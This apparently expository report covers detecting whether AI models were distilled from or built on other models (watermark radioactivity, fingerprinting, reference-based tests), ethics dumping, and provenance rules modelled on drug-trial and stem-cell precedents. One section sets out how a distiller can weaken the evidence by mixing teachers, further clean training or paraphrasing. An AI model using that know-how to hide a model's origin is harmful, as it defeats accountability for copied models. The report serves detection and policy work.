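Comparing weights does not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned from the teacher's answers. If the student started from a downloaded model, the comparison identifies that model, not the teacher. An examiner has to look instead for traces that the teacher's text left in the student's behaviour. The teacher's owner can plant such a trace in advance.

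A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that readers do not notice. In one common method, a secret key and the last few tokens select part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, as the "green list" for the next token. The model picks green tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about a quarter of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

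Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, discovered that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens. The preference becomes visible only over a very large number of tokens. In 600,000 tokens from a clean model, about 150,000 should be green, with a standard deviation of

√(600,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 335.

A count of 151,500 is only a quarter of a percentage point higher, but a count that high would occur by chance about four times in a million. The calculation is valid only if the examiner counts each combination of tokens once. When Sander and colleagues left out part of this precaution, the test wrongly flagged clean models with near certainty.

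In the main experiment, the researchers had a Llama 2 model (the teacher) write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model (the student) on various mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With the student's weights, they detected the watermark at a p-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. When they could only query the student, they needed about 10%. If the teacher's owner had kept all the text it sent to the student's developer, 1% was enough even without the weights. A laboratory that can link an account to a rival, as Anthropic says it did, could therefore run a much stronger test if it also watermarked its text.

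The 2024 method works poorly on some newer watermarks and on reasoning text. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. They set it to wrongly flag no more than one clean model in 1,000. It detected 29% of the student models when the watermark depended on only the previous token, and 1.3% when it depended on the previous three. Their own method detected 79% and 45%, respectively.

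The new method compares the suspect's answers with text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under many decoy keys. The examiner gives each set of text to a small unrelated model and calculates how training on it would change that model's weights. After removing the changes that text from ordinary models would also cause, the examiner ranks the keys by how closely their effects match the suspect's. With M decoys, the p-value is

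p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (M + 1)

so a p-value of 0.1% requires at least 999 decoys. Generating all that text is the main expense, but the teacher's owner can reuse it to test other suspects.

Anthropic has watermarked text generated by Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. The watermarking began too late to settle the dispute over Kimi K3 or the accusations made in February.

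In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave a trace in the student, which a general watermark does only as a side effect. While the teacher writes, their method uses a stand-in for the student to choose the tokens that will make the fingerprint easiest to detect after fine-tuning. They report stronger detection than earlier fingerprints for the same loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and programming, even when they did not know the student's architecture.

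### Identifying a teacher that left no watermark

Without a watermark, an examiner can look for traces of the teacher model's writing style in the student's output. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Shared wording was a poor guide. Common sequences of four parts of speech, such as an article, an adjective, a noun and a verb, worked better. A simple classifier that used these sequences named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. This is evidence that a teacher leaves a trace, but the method is far too unreliable to support an accusation. The classifier also has to pick one of the five models, even if the real teacher is not among them.

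Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For a candidate teacher's answer y to a prompt x, they calculate

f = log q_new(y | x) − log q_old(y | x)

where q_new and q_old are the probabilities that the two versions assign to the answer, averaged over its tokens on the log scale. The true teacher should be the candidate whose answers have become more probable by the largest amount. The method identified the teacher of all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven public models that other people had distilled from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher.

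The method needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which are easy to get for many open-weight models but not for a closed product. It also needs the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method identified none of the seven correctly. A laboratory that hides its model's reasoning to prevent distillation therefore also makes distillation harder for outsiders to prove.

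Deciding whether a model was distilled is harder than identifying its teacher from a list of candidates. The researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher. It made no such errors when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, but it made them in 5 of 19 cases when the calibration had not included that teacher's students. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates its test by training some models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but the study covered only one teacher and one type of student. Repeating this procedure for a model as large as Kimi would be extremely expensive.

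Rawat and colleagues also tested models whose history is unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 was the best match by a wide margin. The dates fit, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and final versions. If R1 did help train QwQ, its influence probably also reached the American Olmo 3 through the OpenThoughts data. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ's preview version ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers also works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying.

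Identifying a model's teacher does not show what the student learned from it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each part of an answer is under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation. If a step is much more probable under the teacher than under the student before distillation, it probably came from the teacher. This could help a regulator judge whether a dangerous ability was imported, but the regulator would need access to all three models.

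### How a distiller can weaken the evidence

Mixing training data from several teachers dilutes each teacher's watermark. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that detection depends on the share of watermarked text in the training data, the watermark's strength, the student's size and the fine-tuning method. A developer who takes a few percent of the data from each of several teachers could fall below the detection threshold for all of them. Using several teachers also blurs the traces of style, and Rawat and colleagues assumed that each student had only one teacher.

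Further training on clean text also weakens the trace. When 10% of the training text had a watermark, further fine-tuning on human writing raised Sander and colleagues' average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That would still be convincing, but they had access to the student's weights. Chang and colleagues found that clean training can hide the trace from an examiner who sees only the student's answers, although it remains easy to find in the weights. In their tests, compressing the student or adding reinforcement learning did not prevent detection.

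Paraphrasing could be more effective, because it replaces the tokens that form the watermark. Sander and colleagues mention it as a countermeasure but did not test it. An experiment by Rawat and colleagues suggests that paraphrasing would also make a teacher's style harder to recognise. When they gave a teacher unusual instructions that changed how it wrote, their method identified the teacher for only two of four students. It did so for three when they showed the candidate teachers samples of the student's writing.

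Public model-written text can also lead to a false accusation, even when a test correctly detects Claude's watermark. A student can acquire the watermark from a dataset that someone else published, or from contractors who used Claude to write training examples, even if its developer never opened false accounts. The amount of watermarked text a test needs offers some guidance about the source. A few stray web pages are unlikely to trigger a test that needs 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data, but a published collection could easily do so.

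A model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude is much weaker evidence. The model predicts its name from its training text and instructions rather than looking up its own history. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, so a model can learn to repeat one without any deliberate distillation. A different name is equally weak evidence of a separate origin, because a distiller can delete every answer that mentions the teacher, and a seller can rename a model with a one-line system prompt. The identifier that exposed Kimi inside Composer 2 was better evidence because it came from Cursor's software, not from the model's description of itself.

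### Why a small error rate can still mislead

A test with a 1% false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if few of the models tested are derivatives. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 100 are derivatives of a restricted model. If the test detects 80% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models, it will flag 80 derivatives and 99 unrelated models. Only 45% of the flagged models (80 of 179) would be derivatives. Even if the test detected all 100 derivatives, that share would rise only to about half.

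In Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were true derivatives, so even a random accusation would probably have been right. If only 1% of models were derivatives, a much smaller share of accusations would be correct at the same error rates.

A lower false-positive rate would make many more of the accusations correct. At the rates Chang and colleagues report for the easiest watermark, the regulator would flag 79 true derivatives and about 10 unrelated models, so 89% of the accusations would be correct. The regulator could also give the 179 flagged models a second test with the same error rates as the first, which would leave 64 derivatives and about one unrelated model. But this works only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two tests that both rely on similar answers would probably flag the same unrelated models.

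The original test is also much more reliable when the regulator already has grounds for suspicion. If 50 of 100 suspected models are derivatives, the test will flag 40 of those 50 and probably wrongly flag no more than one of the others. Account records, an unexplained jump in ability or a whistleblower could supply the grounds for suspicion. Most of these tests are therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to screening every model on the market. The weight comparison is an exception, because its p-values for related models are so small that false alarms would be negligible even among millions of models.

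| Route | What a test can show | Standard of evidence | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, with the product's weights | The product shares an ancestor with a public model | Very strong; Zhu and colleagues found all 69 related pairs, but their disguise-resistant version has no exact guarantee | The seller |
| Open weights, with queries and the training order | The product descends from a particular training run | Strong, with an exact false-positive rate | The base model's developer |
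| Open weights, with queries only | The product answers more like one public model than like the controls | Moderate; similar training data can cause false accusations, and evasion is untested | None, if the product is on sale |
| Distillation from a watermarked teacher | The teacher's text was in the student's training data | Strong if positive; Chang and colleagues missed 21% to 55% of students in their main tests | The teacher's owner, who has the key |
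| Distillation without a watermark | One candidate teacher fits better than the others | Good with the teacher's reasoning and an earlier version of the student; poor without them | The student's developer, unless the weights are public |
| Synthetic data | Watermarked text from a particular model reached the student, but not who obtained it | Strong if the share is large enough; weak on intent | The teacher's owner for the test, and the student's developer for the history of the data |

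## Ethics dumping in research ethics

Scientists sometimes run experiments abroad that their own countries would forbid, then bring the results home. Research ethicists call this ethics dumping, and for years they have had to consider whether anyone should use such results. A similar question remains about an AI model even after its source has been traced, and several authors have applied the idea of ethics dumping to AI.

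### A funding call in 2013

The European Commission introduced the term "ethics dumping" in a call for research proposals in December 2013. Its *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014–2015* (2013) offered €2.3 million for a project to reduce the practice, by which it meant taking abroad research methods that Europeans would reject as unethical at home. The name comes from trade. As Bélisle-Pipon and Victor explain in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, a company dumps goods when it sells them abroad so cheaply that it drives local competitors out of the market.

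The European Commission was worried about European organisations that did sensitive research outside the Union without proper oversight, especially in poorer countries. On the web page for its call, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, it also said it expected the project to make research from outside the Union "acceptable and exploitable in the EU". It did not say what should happen to results that researchers had already obtained unethically.

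### Kenya, China and India

Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021) analysed 28 cases in *Ethics Dumping*, each of which met three conditions: a partner from a rich country took part in a project in a poorer one; someone did something that the rich country would have prohibited, severely restricted or considered unethical; and the research harmed or exploited people, institutions, animals or the environment.

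In 2013 the British press alleged that a neuroscientist at a British university had avoided British law by running his experiments on primates in Nairobi. He was seeking treatments for strokes, spinal injuries and motor neurone disease, and he accepted that Britain would not have allowed the work. The primates also came from the wild, a source that Britain prohibits.

In another case, in 1995, a team from an American university collected blood from tens of thousands of poor villagers in the Chinese province of Anhui and took the samples to the United States. A drug company that helped pay for the project obtained the villagers' genetic information, claimed to own the relevant patents and attracted many millions of dollars in investment. Each villager got a free meal and up to $3 for expenses and lost wages.

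The most serious of the well-known cases comes from India, where American funders supported research on cervical cancer screening between 1998 and 2015. Schroeder reports in *What is ethics dumping?* that the researchers left 141,000 women in a comparison group unscreened, and that 254 of them died of cervical cancer. American standards would have required the researchers to offer these women smear tests. Screening would not have prevented every death, but it was an established method that the researchers knew about.

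Two members of Schroeder's team read all 28 cases separately, then together identified six causes of the dumping: patronising attitudes, an unfair split of benefits and burdens, disregard for local culture, double standards, lack of due diligence and lack of transparency. The Kenyan experiments are an example of double standards, in which researchers knowingly go where the rules are weaker. Many of the other problems came from ignorance. For instance, an American university developed a banana with extra beta-carotene to treat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda, which already had ordinary bananas that contained more of it.

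Schroeder and colleagues offer the six causes as a proposal rather than a definitive list. Because they studied only cases of ethics dumping, their analysis can't show how common the practice is, or how often strict rules at home drive research abroad. It does suggest that evading rules is only part of the problem, and that many researchers need better local advice more than a ban.

### The TRUST code and the European funding rule

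The Commission funded a project called TRUST, which produced a code of conduct for research in poorer countries. More than 50 people, including members of the South African San Institute, drafted it under Schroeder's leadership (TRUST, 2018). The code has 23 short articles on fairness, respect, care and honesty. The opening articles require research to be relevant to the place where it happens, because otherwise local people bear its burdens without benefiting. They also require researchers to tell participants what they found. In animal research, the stricter country's standards always apply.

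*Europe's biggest research fund cracks down on 'ethics dumping'* (Nordling, 2018) reported that the Commission would examine applications to its €80 billion fund more closely. In August 2018, the Commission adopted the code, and universities, publishers and other funders later adopted it too.

EU law requires applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's current research fund, to confirm that a member state would have authorised any work planned outside the Union, according to guidelines from the University of Trento (2025). UPC, a technical university in Barcelona, tells its researchers that the fund can't pay for work abroad that every member state prohibits. The Council of the EU has included a similar exclusion in its text for the next research programme, from 2028 to 2034. The National Rectors' Conferences (2026) have proposed wording for that programme that would also require applicants to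 confirm that they will follow the TRUST code.

An experiment passes the test if a single member state allows it, so the fund can pay for it in Nairobi even if the other 26 countries ban it. The test also covers only people who ask for EU money, so a company that pays for its own research abroad doesn't have to confirm that any member state would allow it.

Even so, the method is sensible. It compares what the researchers plan to do with what European rules would allow, without rating the other country's laws as a whole. It works because applicants know what the research will involve and must describe it before they receive funding. A company that downloads a finished model gets it after the work is done and usually knows little about that work.

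### Floridi's second half: importing the results

The Commission's definition covers only the export of research. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) defines digital ethics dumping as both exporting research on digital products or services in ways that would be ethically unacceptable at home and importing the outcomes of such research. He therefore treats it as a problem for consumers as well as researchers.

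Floridi gives two examples. Countries often ban farmers from growing genetically modified crops but allow companies to import them. And a company could train a face recognition system on people's personal data in a country with weak privacy laws, then bring the system to Europe. Collecting the data that way in Europe would have broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But Floridi expects the company could use the finished system there without a penalty or much disapproval.

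The face recognition example supports his argument better than the crop example does. A country that bans growing a modified crop to keep it from spreading into neighbouring fields can consistently allow imported flour, which poses no such risk. But the people whose faces the company used were wronged no matter where the system ends up. Whether a country is hypocritical to forbid a practice and buy the result therefore depends on why it forbids the practice.

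Floridi considers imports harder to police than exports. A public funder can inspect a research plan before paying for it, but a buyer sees only the product, and the problem is "fuzzier, less visibly problematic". Private companies do much of the research on digital products and can move it abroad without asking a funder. He recommends a certification system for public and private buyers, and reliable information about where digital products come from. Without these, he argues, Europe would be careful about its own research but relaxed about using the results of unethical research done elsewhere.

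Certification can miss ethical problems in imported research, an older parallel to imported AI capabilities. *Handling Ethics Dumping and Neo-Colonial Research* (Teixeira da Silva, 2022) discusses a paper on the genomes of San people in Namibia that *Nature* published in 2010. Several ethics boards had approved the research, but the San community had not approved the publication, and its leaders considered some of the conclusions discriminatory. The journal neither corrected nor retracted the paper. Teixeira da Silva wants journals to publish consent documents and ethics approvals alongside such papers. That would have helped readers check the approvals, but the approvals were not the problem. A certificate for an AI system would similarly cover only what its issuer asked about.

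Floridi's definition may not cover a company that downloads a foreign model. The word "such" in the part about importing seems to limit that part to research that someone had moved abroad. But Floridi also warns that European organisations may "independently" import systems whose development would have been unacceptable in Europe. On that broader reading, a company could take part in ethics dumping without any involvement in the research.

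### Health data and AI

The most detailed application to AI concerns medical data. Van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026) examine three laws in *Accounting for EU external effects*. They argue that strict European rules give developers a reason to collect health data in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, and that EU law doesn't stop them from using it.

They argue that the GDPR does not protect people outside the EU unless a company targets them, so a European developer could train a model on those people's health records without following it. That probably overstates the gap. The GDPR also applies to data that a company handles as part of the work of a European office, wherever the patients live. A Dutch company that trained a model on Kenyan patients' records in Amsterdam should therefore have to comply. The gap is much clearer if a company without a European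 office collects the records and trains the model outside the EU. A European hospital that buys the model gets its weights, not the patient records, so there may be no handling of the records in Europe for the GDPR to regulate.

The AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to train high-risk systems, which include most medical AI. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues point out that these requirements, such as relevance and representativeness, don't cover whether patients agreed to the use of their data. Medical device rules require manufacturers to follow international ethical principles in clinical investigations, but don't extend those principles to data from health apps or observational studies. Many AI devices also reach the market without a clinical investigation.

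The authors propose that the EU make access to its market depend on ethical data collection, much as it already does for medicines tested abroad. They support their claim of a legal gap better than their claim that strict European rules have pushed data collection abroad. They describe three trends in Africa but tie only one, large-scale data extraction, directly to European rules, and they acknowledge that its full extent is hard to trace because developers keep their sources secret.

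Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use "ethics dumping" differently, to mean developers and regulators leaving ethical problems to users who can't deal with them. They cite OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text after nearly 30% of the users it surveyed said a watermark would make them less likely to use ChatGPT. Other people then had to find their own ways to tell who had used it. A developer that publishes weights without safeguards also leaves others to deal with the ethical problems. But a company can do this entirely within one country, so the term, used this way, has little to do with differences between countries' rules.

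### How well the analogy fits

Schroeder and colleagues' three conditions help show where importing a capability resembles ethics dumping. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 fits these conditions poorly.

In the classic cases, the party that benefits also arranges the work. The British neuroscientist chose to experiment in Nairobi and could have stopped. But nothing suggests that Cursor commissioned Kimi or had any say in how Moonshot trained it. A much closer parallel would be an American laboratory paying a foreign partner to do a training run that American law prohibited.

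It's also unclear whether American rules would have prohibited anything Moonshot did. California's law on advanced models applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 almost certainly took far less. If American rules would have allowed the same work, an American importer isn't evading them by using the model.

The biggest difference is in who is harmed and when. The research in Anhui and India had already affected particular people, the villagers and the women who took part. If a developer doesn't test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the omission may never harm anyone, or it may contribute years later to the deaths of strangers, who could live in the importing country. In the classic cases, the rich country received the benefits and the burdens stayed behind, but a country that imports an untested model also imports its risks.

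The two sides are also more equal than in ethics dumping, which usually involves a rich institution and people who are too poor or too badly informed to refuse. Moonshot is a well-funded company that chose to publish its model. The analogy is closest when a developer has wronged identifiable people to build a model, for example by copying their medical records without permission, and weakest when the only complaint is too little testing.

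### Complicity, encouragement and danger

People may object to using an imported model for any of three reasons. The first is complicity, which means profiting from a wrong someone else has already committed. The second is encouragement, because using the model may reward the developer and lead to more of the same conduct. The third is that the model itself is dangerous.

These complaints don't always apply together. If scientists had used the blood from Anhui to develop a safe asthma drug, the villagers would still have had a bad deal, so the complaint of complicity would remain. If a developer has gone out of business, using its model can't reward that developer, although other developers may notice that people were willing to use the model. A model can also be dangerous even if its developer wronged nobody and followed every rule.

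| Route | Complicity | Encouragement | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Strong if the developer wronged people to build the model, since the importer uses that same model | Strong if the importer pays or publicises the developer; weaker if it uses the model free and in secret | Strong, because hidden behaviours and untested abilities arrive with the weights |
| Distillation | Less direct for wrongs done in building the teacher; the copying may itself wrong the teacher's owner | Depends on whether the owner gains from the student's use of its model | Abilities may arrive without the teacher's refusals |
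| Synthetic data | Hard to establish if the importer doesn't know which model wrote the data | Usually weak, because the model's developer may never learn of the use | Abilities or habits may arrive unnoticed |

Encouragement is the hardest of the three to judge for open weights. Even unpaid use can reward a developer. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, but Alibaba publicises its download totals, and popular free models can attract customers to its paid cloud services. Cursor's commercial partnership rewarded Moonshot more directly. One company's decision probably makes little difference to a developer with millions of users, so this complaint applies more to a whole country's policy than to a single importer.

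Covert distillation has an unusual victim. If Moonshot improved Kimi with answers it obtained from Claude through fraudulent accounts, the injured party is Anthropic, and an American company that builds on Kimi might be profiting from a wrong against another American company. This is more like buying goods from a dishonest supplier than exploiting villagers, and the protections in the TRUST code would be little help.

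Each complaint calls for a different response. An importer can address danger by testing the model, adding safeguards or choosing another one. To avoid encouraging bad conduct, it can refuse to pay the developer or buy only from developers that improve their practices. To address complicity, it may have to compensate the people who were wronged or obtain their consent, and safety testing cannot replace either.

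### When "weaker" means "different"

Objectors can reply that the foreign rules may not be weaker. Floridi himself acknowledges that in digital ethics the other country's framework is "perhaps just different". AI has no standard as widely accepted as medicine's Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects. When a Japanese laboratory trains a model on articles that European law would have protected, for example, it is following a different view of copyright, and Europeans can't assume that theirs is better.

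But a country with less oversight does not necessarily approve of what visitors do there. Kenya requires local approval for all research on people or animals. The heads of its ethics committees told researchers that foreign scientists had dismissed this as unnecessary because a committee at home had already approved their work. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered the genes of human embryos to make the resulting children resistant to HIV, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In such cases, critics abroad can appeal to standards that the host country shares.

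Where the standards do differ, an importing country has to defend its own on the merits. The objection is weakest when the complaint is about danger. A model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent threatens people under any legal system, so the importing country can keep it out without judging another country's values.

### Imposing standards on other countries

Countries with strict rules are often rich, and their standards can become a condition of trade for other countries. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues warn that their own proposals could spread "Western-style" norms to countries that had no part in writing them. Critics also suspect economic motives. They have some evidence, because the Commission wrote in its 2013 call that high ethical standards around the world would create a "level playing field" for research competitiveness.

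One reply is that Europe is taking responsibility for harm that its own companies and consumers help cause. This is convincing when a European company commissions the work, but less so when it only downloads the result. A country can still decide what people may sell within its borders, and a foreign developer whose model is refused there remains free to train and sell it elsewhere. But the developer may have little choice in practice if the country is one of its largest markets. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues therefore suggest international agreements that poorer countries help write, either alongside European rules or in place of them.

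Under Article 8 of the TRUST code, which Schroeder quotes, research is not "a mission-driven exercise to impose different ethical values". If researchers from a rich country and local people can't agree on an acceptable way to do the work, it should not go ahead. Together with the ban on double standards, this means that a project has to satisfy both sides, and either can stop it. A similar rule for AI would work for joint projects but not for published weights, because the developer has finished the work by the time an importer appears, and nobody is left to negotiate with.

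### Refusing results after the harm is done

Discarding the Indian screening results would not bring back any of the women who died, and it might deprive other women of useful knowledge. If the experiments in Nairobi led to a treatment for strokes, a boycott would harm patients, not the neuroscientist. Schroeder and colleagues reject scientific progress and even poverty reduction as excuses for ethics dumping, but that is an argument against doing the research, and it doesn't settle whether people should use the results afterwards.

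Supporters of refusal can answer that it protects the next group of people by making unethical research less rewarding. This argument, that using the results encourages more such research, depends on whether developers would change their behaviour in response to a refusal. One country's refusal may not be enough to change it if the model is free to download and popular in many countries.

People can also respond to a past wrong in ways other than refusal. When researchers studied an antiviral drug from the Samoan mamala tree, an agreement gave the people of Samoa half of the royalties from the genetic information, as Teixeira da Silva notes. He also reports that the San wanted more genetic research after the dispute over their genomes, so boycotting all such research in their name would have gone against their wishes. They now have their own code for researchers who want to work with them.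 The people whose records went into a medical model might likewise prefer payment or better health care to a ban. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues caution that free access to the model may be worth little to people who lack the equipment to run it.

These remedies require someone who can be compensated or consulted, so they fit poorly when a developer has skipped a safety test. The objection that refusal comes too late is also weaker in that case, because the harm may not have happened yet. Refusing the model could protect people, but only if refusal reduces the number of people exposed to it.

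## Provenance requirements and their precedents

A provenance requirement makes a seller or importer declare, and sometimes prove, how a product was made. Floridi called for reliable information of this kind about digital products, and the House chairmen want suppliers to list the models inside their software. Lawmakers can learn from older rules. The United States and the European Union accept foreign drug trials only if the researchers met certain standards. Germany allows imports of embryonic stem cells only if they were derived before a fixed date, and the EU bars cosmetics whose proof of safety relies on animal tests.

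In each case, the law applies when something enters the territory, but whether it is admitted depends on what people did abroad. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues call this "territorial extension", a term from the legal scholar Joanne Scott. A foreign laboratory that doesn't want access to the market can ignore the rule.

### Drug trials and equivalent standards

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can run a trial abroad without filing one and still use the results to seek American approval, on two conditions set out in the FDA's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*. The trial must have followed good clinical practice, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site if it thinks it needs to. Good clinical practice covers the quality of the data and the treatment of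 participants. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts, and participants must freely consent, except in some emergencies.

The company has to describe how it met the standard. The description must cover eleven items listed in the regulation, including the investigators' qualifications, the committee's decision, how the researchers obtained consent and what incentives they offered participants. A company that can't meet a requirement may explain why, or propose another way to achieve the same purpose, and the FDA can waive the requirement if that would serve public health.

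Until 2008 the FDA instead required foreign trials to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected participants more. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) explains that the agency dropped this rule because the World Medical Association could change the Declaration without American consent, and because the US government already disagreed with parts of the 2000 version, such as its statements on placebos. Several commenters objected that the Declaration was the recognised international standard. An AI regulator that adopted an outside body's standard would likewise have to keep using an old version or accept changes that it had no part in making.

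The FDA doesn't accept data from a trial that fails its test as support for an application, but it still examines the data in case they show that a drug is dangerous. The EU is stricter about applications to run new trials. Under Article 25 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), assessors must disregard data from a foreign trial unless the researchers followed principles equivalent to the EU's on participants' rights and safety and the reliability of the results. For newer trials, the researchers must also have entered the trial in a public register before it began. A separate law on approval to sell a medicine requires a statement that foreign trials met the EU's ethical requirements, according to van Kolfschooten and colleagues.

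The American treatment of bad data makes more sense for AI. If a laboratory that broke the rules has evidence that its model can help make a biological weapon, a regulator should want to see that evidence.

### How regulators check foreign trials

The FDA inspects few clinical trial sites. In trials for drugs approved in fiscal year 2008, it inspected 1.9% of American sites and 0.7% of foreign ones, according to its parent department (HHS, 2013). The imbalance has persisted. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) that 28% of inspections between 2012 and early 2023 took place abroad, although about two thirds of the investigators running trials in a subset of drug applications were foreign. GAO could not calculate how much of the foreign research the FDA had inspected, because the FDA has no complete list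 of those involved.

The FDA partly compensates by choosing carefully whom to inspect. A program ranks the investigators in each application by 23 risk factors, such as the number of participants, deaths and complaints, and staff usually pick three to five to inspect. An investigator whose results matter greatly to the application is therefore much more likely than average to be inspected.

Few inspections lead to serious action. GAO reported that 3% of inspections between 2012 and 2020 found serious deficiencies. *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 0.3% of 2,386 inspections between 2017 and 2023 required official action. This may reflect good compliance, but inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that the problems they found, such as failures to follow the research plan, did not receive more serious ratings.

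When a regulator does act, the effects can be large. An inspection of Synapse Labs, an Indian company that tested generic medicines, found irregularities in its data. European regulators then recommended suspending almost 400 medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*. The European Commission made the recommendation binding in May 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse* (2024) reports no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. Manufacturers could get the suspension lifted by supplying better data, and countries could postpone it for up to two years for medicines that patients badly needed.

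Access for inspectors has since become a political issue in Washington. In August 2026, after three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, Republicans John Moolenaar and Ben Cline asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency had recently audited the site. Moolenaar is one of the two chairmen behind the November report on Chinese AI models. In September, the FDA promised more foreign inspections but did not single out China. According to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*, officials wrote that the policy was "not protectionism", although the agency is also trying to bring early-stage trials back to the United States.

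### An equivalence rule for models

A similar rule for AI would admit a model if its developer had met standards equivalent to the importing country's. The developer might have to show that it had tested for dangerous capabilities before release, protected the weights from intruders and collected its data lawfully. The country could also borrow the European idea of advance registration. If developers had to register their planned safety tests before training, they would find it harder to publish only the favourable results.

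The drug precedent is hard to apply to AI mainly because it relies on the company needing the regulator's approval. A drug company pays for the trial, chooses the site and can't sell the drug without approval, so it has a strong reason to keep the records. Moonshot needed no American approval to publish Kimi K2.5. When Cursor later built Composer 2 on it, Cursor could describe its own work but couldn't make Moonshot disclose its records. Equivalence should therefore work best for a foreign developer that sells its own model in the importing country, and worst for weights that a developer has posted online.

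AI also has no agreed counterpart to good clinical practice. Drug regulators in different countries had spent years harmonising their requirements before the FDA changed its rule in 2008. An importing country could write its own AI standard, but it would then have to decide whether Chinese and American tests of hacking ability were equivalent if they used different tasks.

The Synapse case offers a useful remedy. If a regulator discovers that a developer's safety tests were unreliable, it can suspend sales until someone repeats them, and give more time to companies that can't quickly replace the model. This works because tests can be repeated, but new evidence won't remove a fault in how the developer gathered its training data.

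### Stem cells and the German cut-off date

German law makes it a crime to derive stem cells from human embryos, because doing so destroys the embryo. German scientists wanted to study these cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Parliament settled on a compromise, the Stem Cell Act, which took effect in July 2002. Nationaler Ethikrat (2007), the country's ethics council at the time, explains that the Act bans imports of embryonic stem cells in principle but permits them for research under strict conditions.

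The most distinctive condition was that the cells had to have been derived abroad before January 1, 2002. That date had already passed when parliament debated the law, so German demand could not lead foreign laboratories to destroy more embryos. The Act also requires that the embryos were left over from fertility treatment and that nobody paid for them.

A government body, the Robert Koch Institute, decides on each application with advice from an ethics commission. According to a document from the Bundestag (2008), Germany's parliament, both check that the research has important aims, that scientists have answered what they can by other means such as animal experiments, and that the remaining questions are likely to be answerable only with human embryonic cells. The age of the cells is comparatively easy to prove, because laboratories name each cell line and usually publish its origin, and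 a genetic test can confirm which line a sample came from.

Scientists soon complained that the permitted stem cell lines were ageing and that newer ones were better. In April 2008 parliament voted 346 to 228 to move the cutoff date to May 1, 2007, and rejected motions to ban the research completely or drop the date, according to The Scientist's *Germany eases stem cell law*. A bill in the Bundestag (2008) described the change as one-time ("einmalig") and said the law would still guard against prompting the destruction of embryos abroad.

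Under the new date, the authorities had approved imports of 23 newer cell lines by the end of 2009, according to a report by the Bundesregierung, the German government. Parliament has not moved the date again, and the permit system was still running when the Bundesregierung (2025) published its eleventh report on the Act. Lawmakers can evidently move a cut-off date once without moving it every few years. But scientists found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells with similar abilities, which probably made it easier to keep the date unchanged.

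Critics attacked the compromise as either too permissive or too restrictive. Some members of parliament worried that it showed too little respect for human dignity, since Germany would benefit from embryos that others had destroyed. Researchers could rarely use European funding for this work because of the restrictions, according to DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*. DW quoted Hermann Barth, a member of the ethics council, defending a later date as long as it remained in the past.

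### A cut-off date for models

A cut-off date for AI would let companies use foreign models published before a certain day but not later ones from developers without adequate safeguards. This would address the complaint that imports encourage bad conduct, because an importer could no longer reward a developer for skipping tests on its next model. The rule would also be easy to administer for open weights, because if a website holds a dated copy of the file, anyone can check that an importer's copy matches it.

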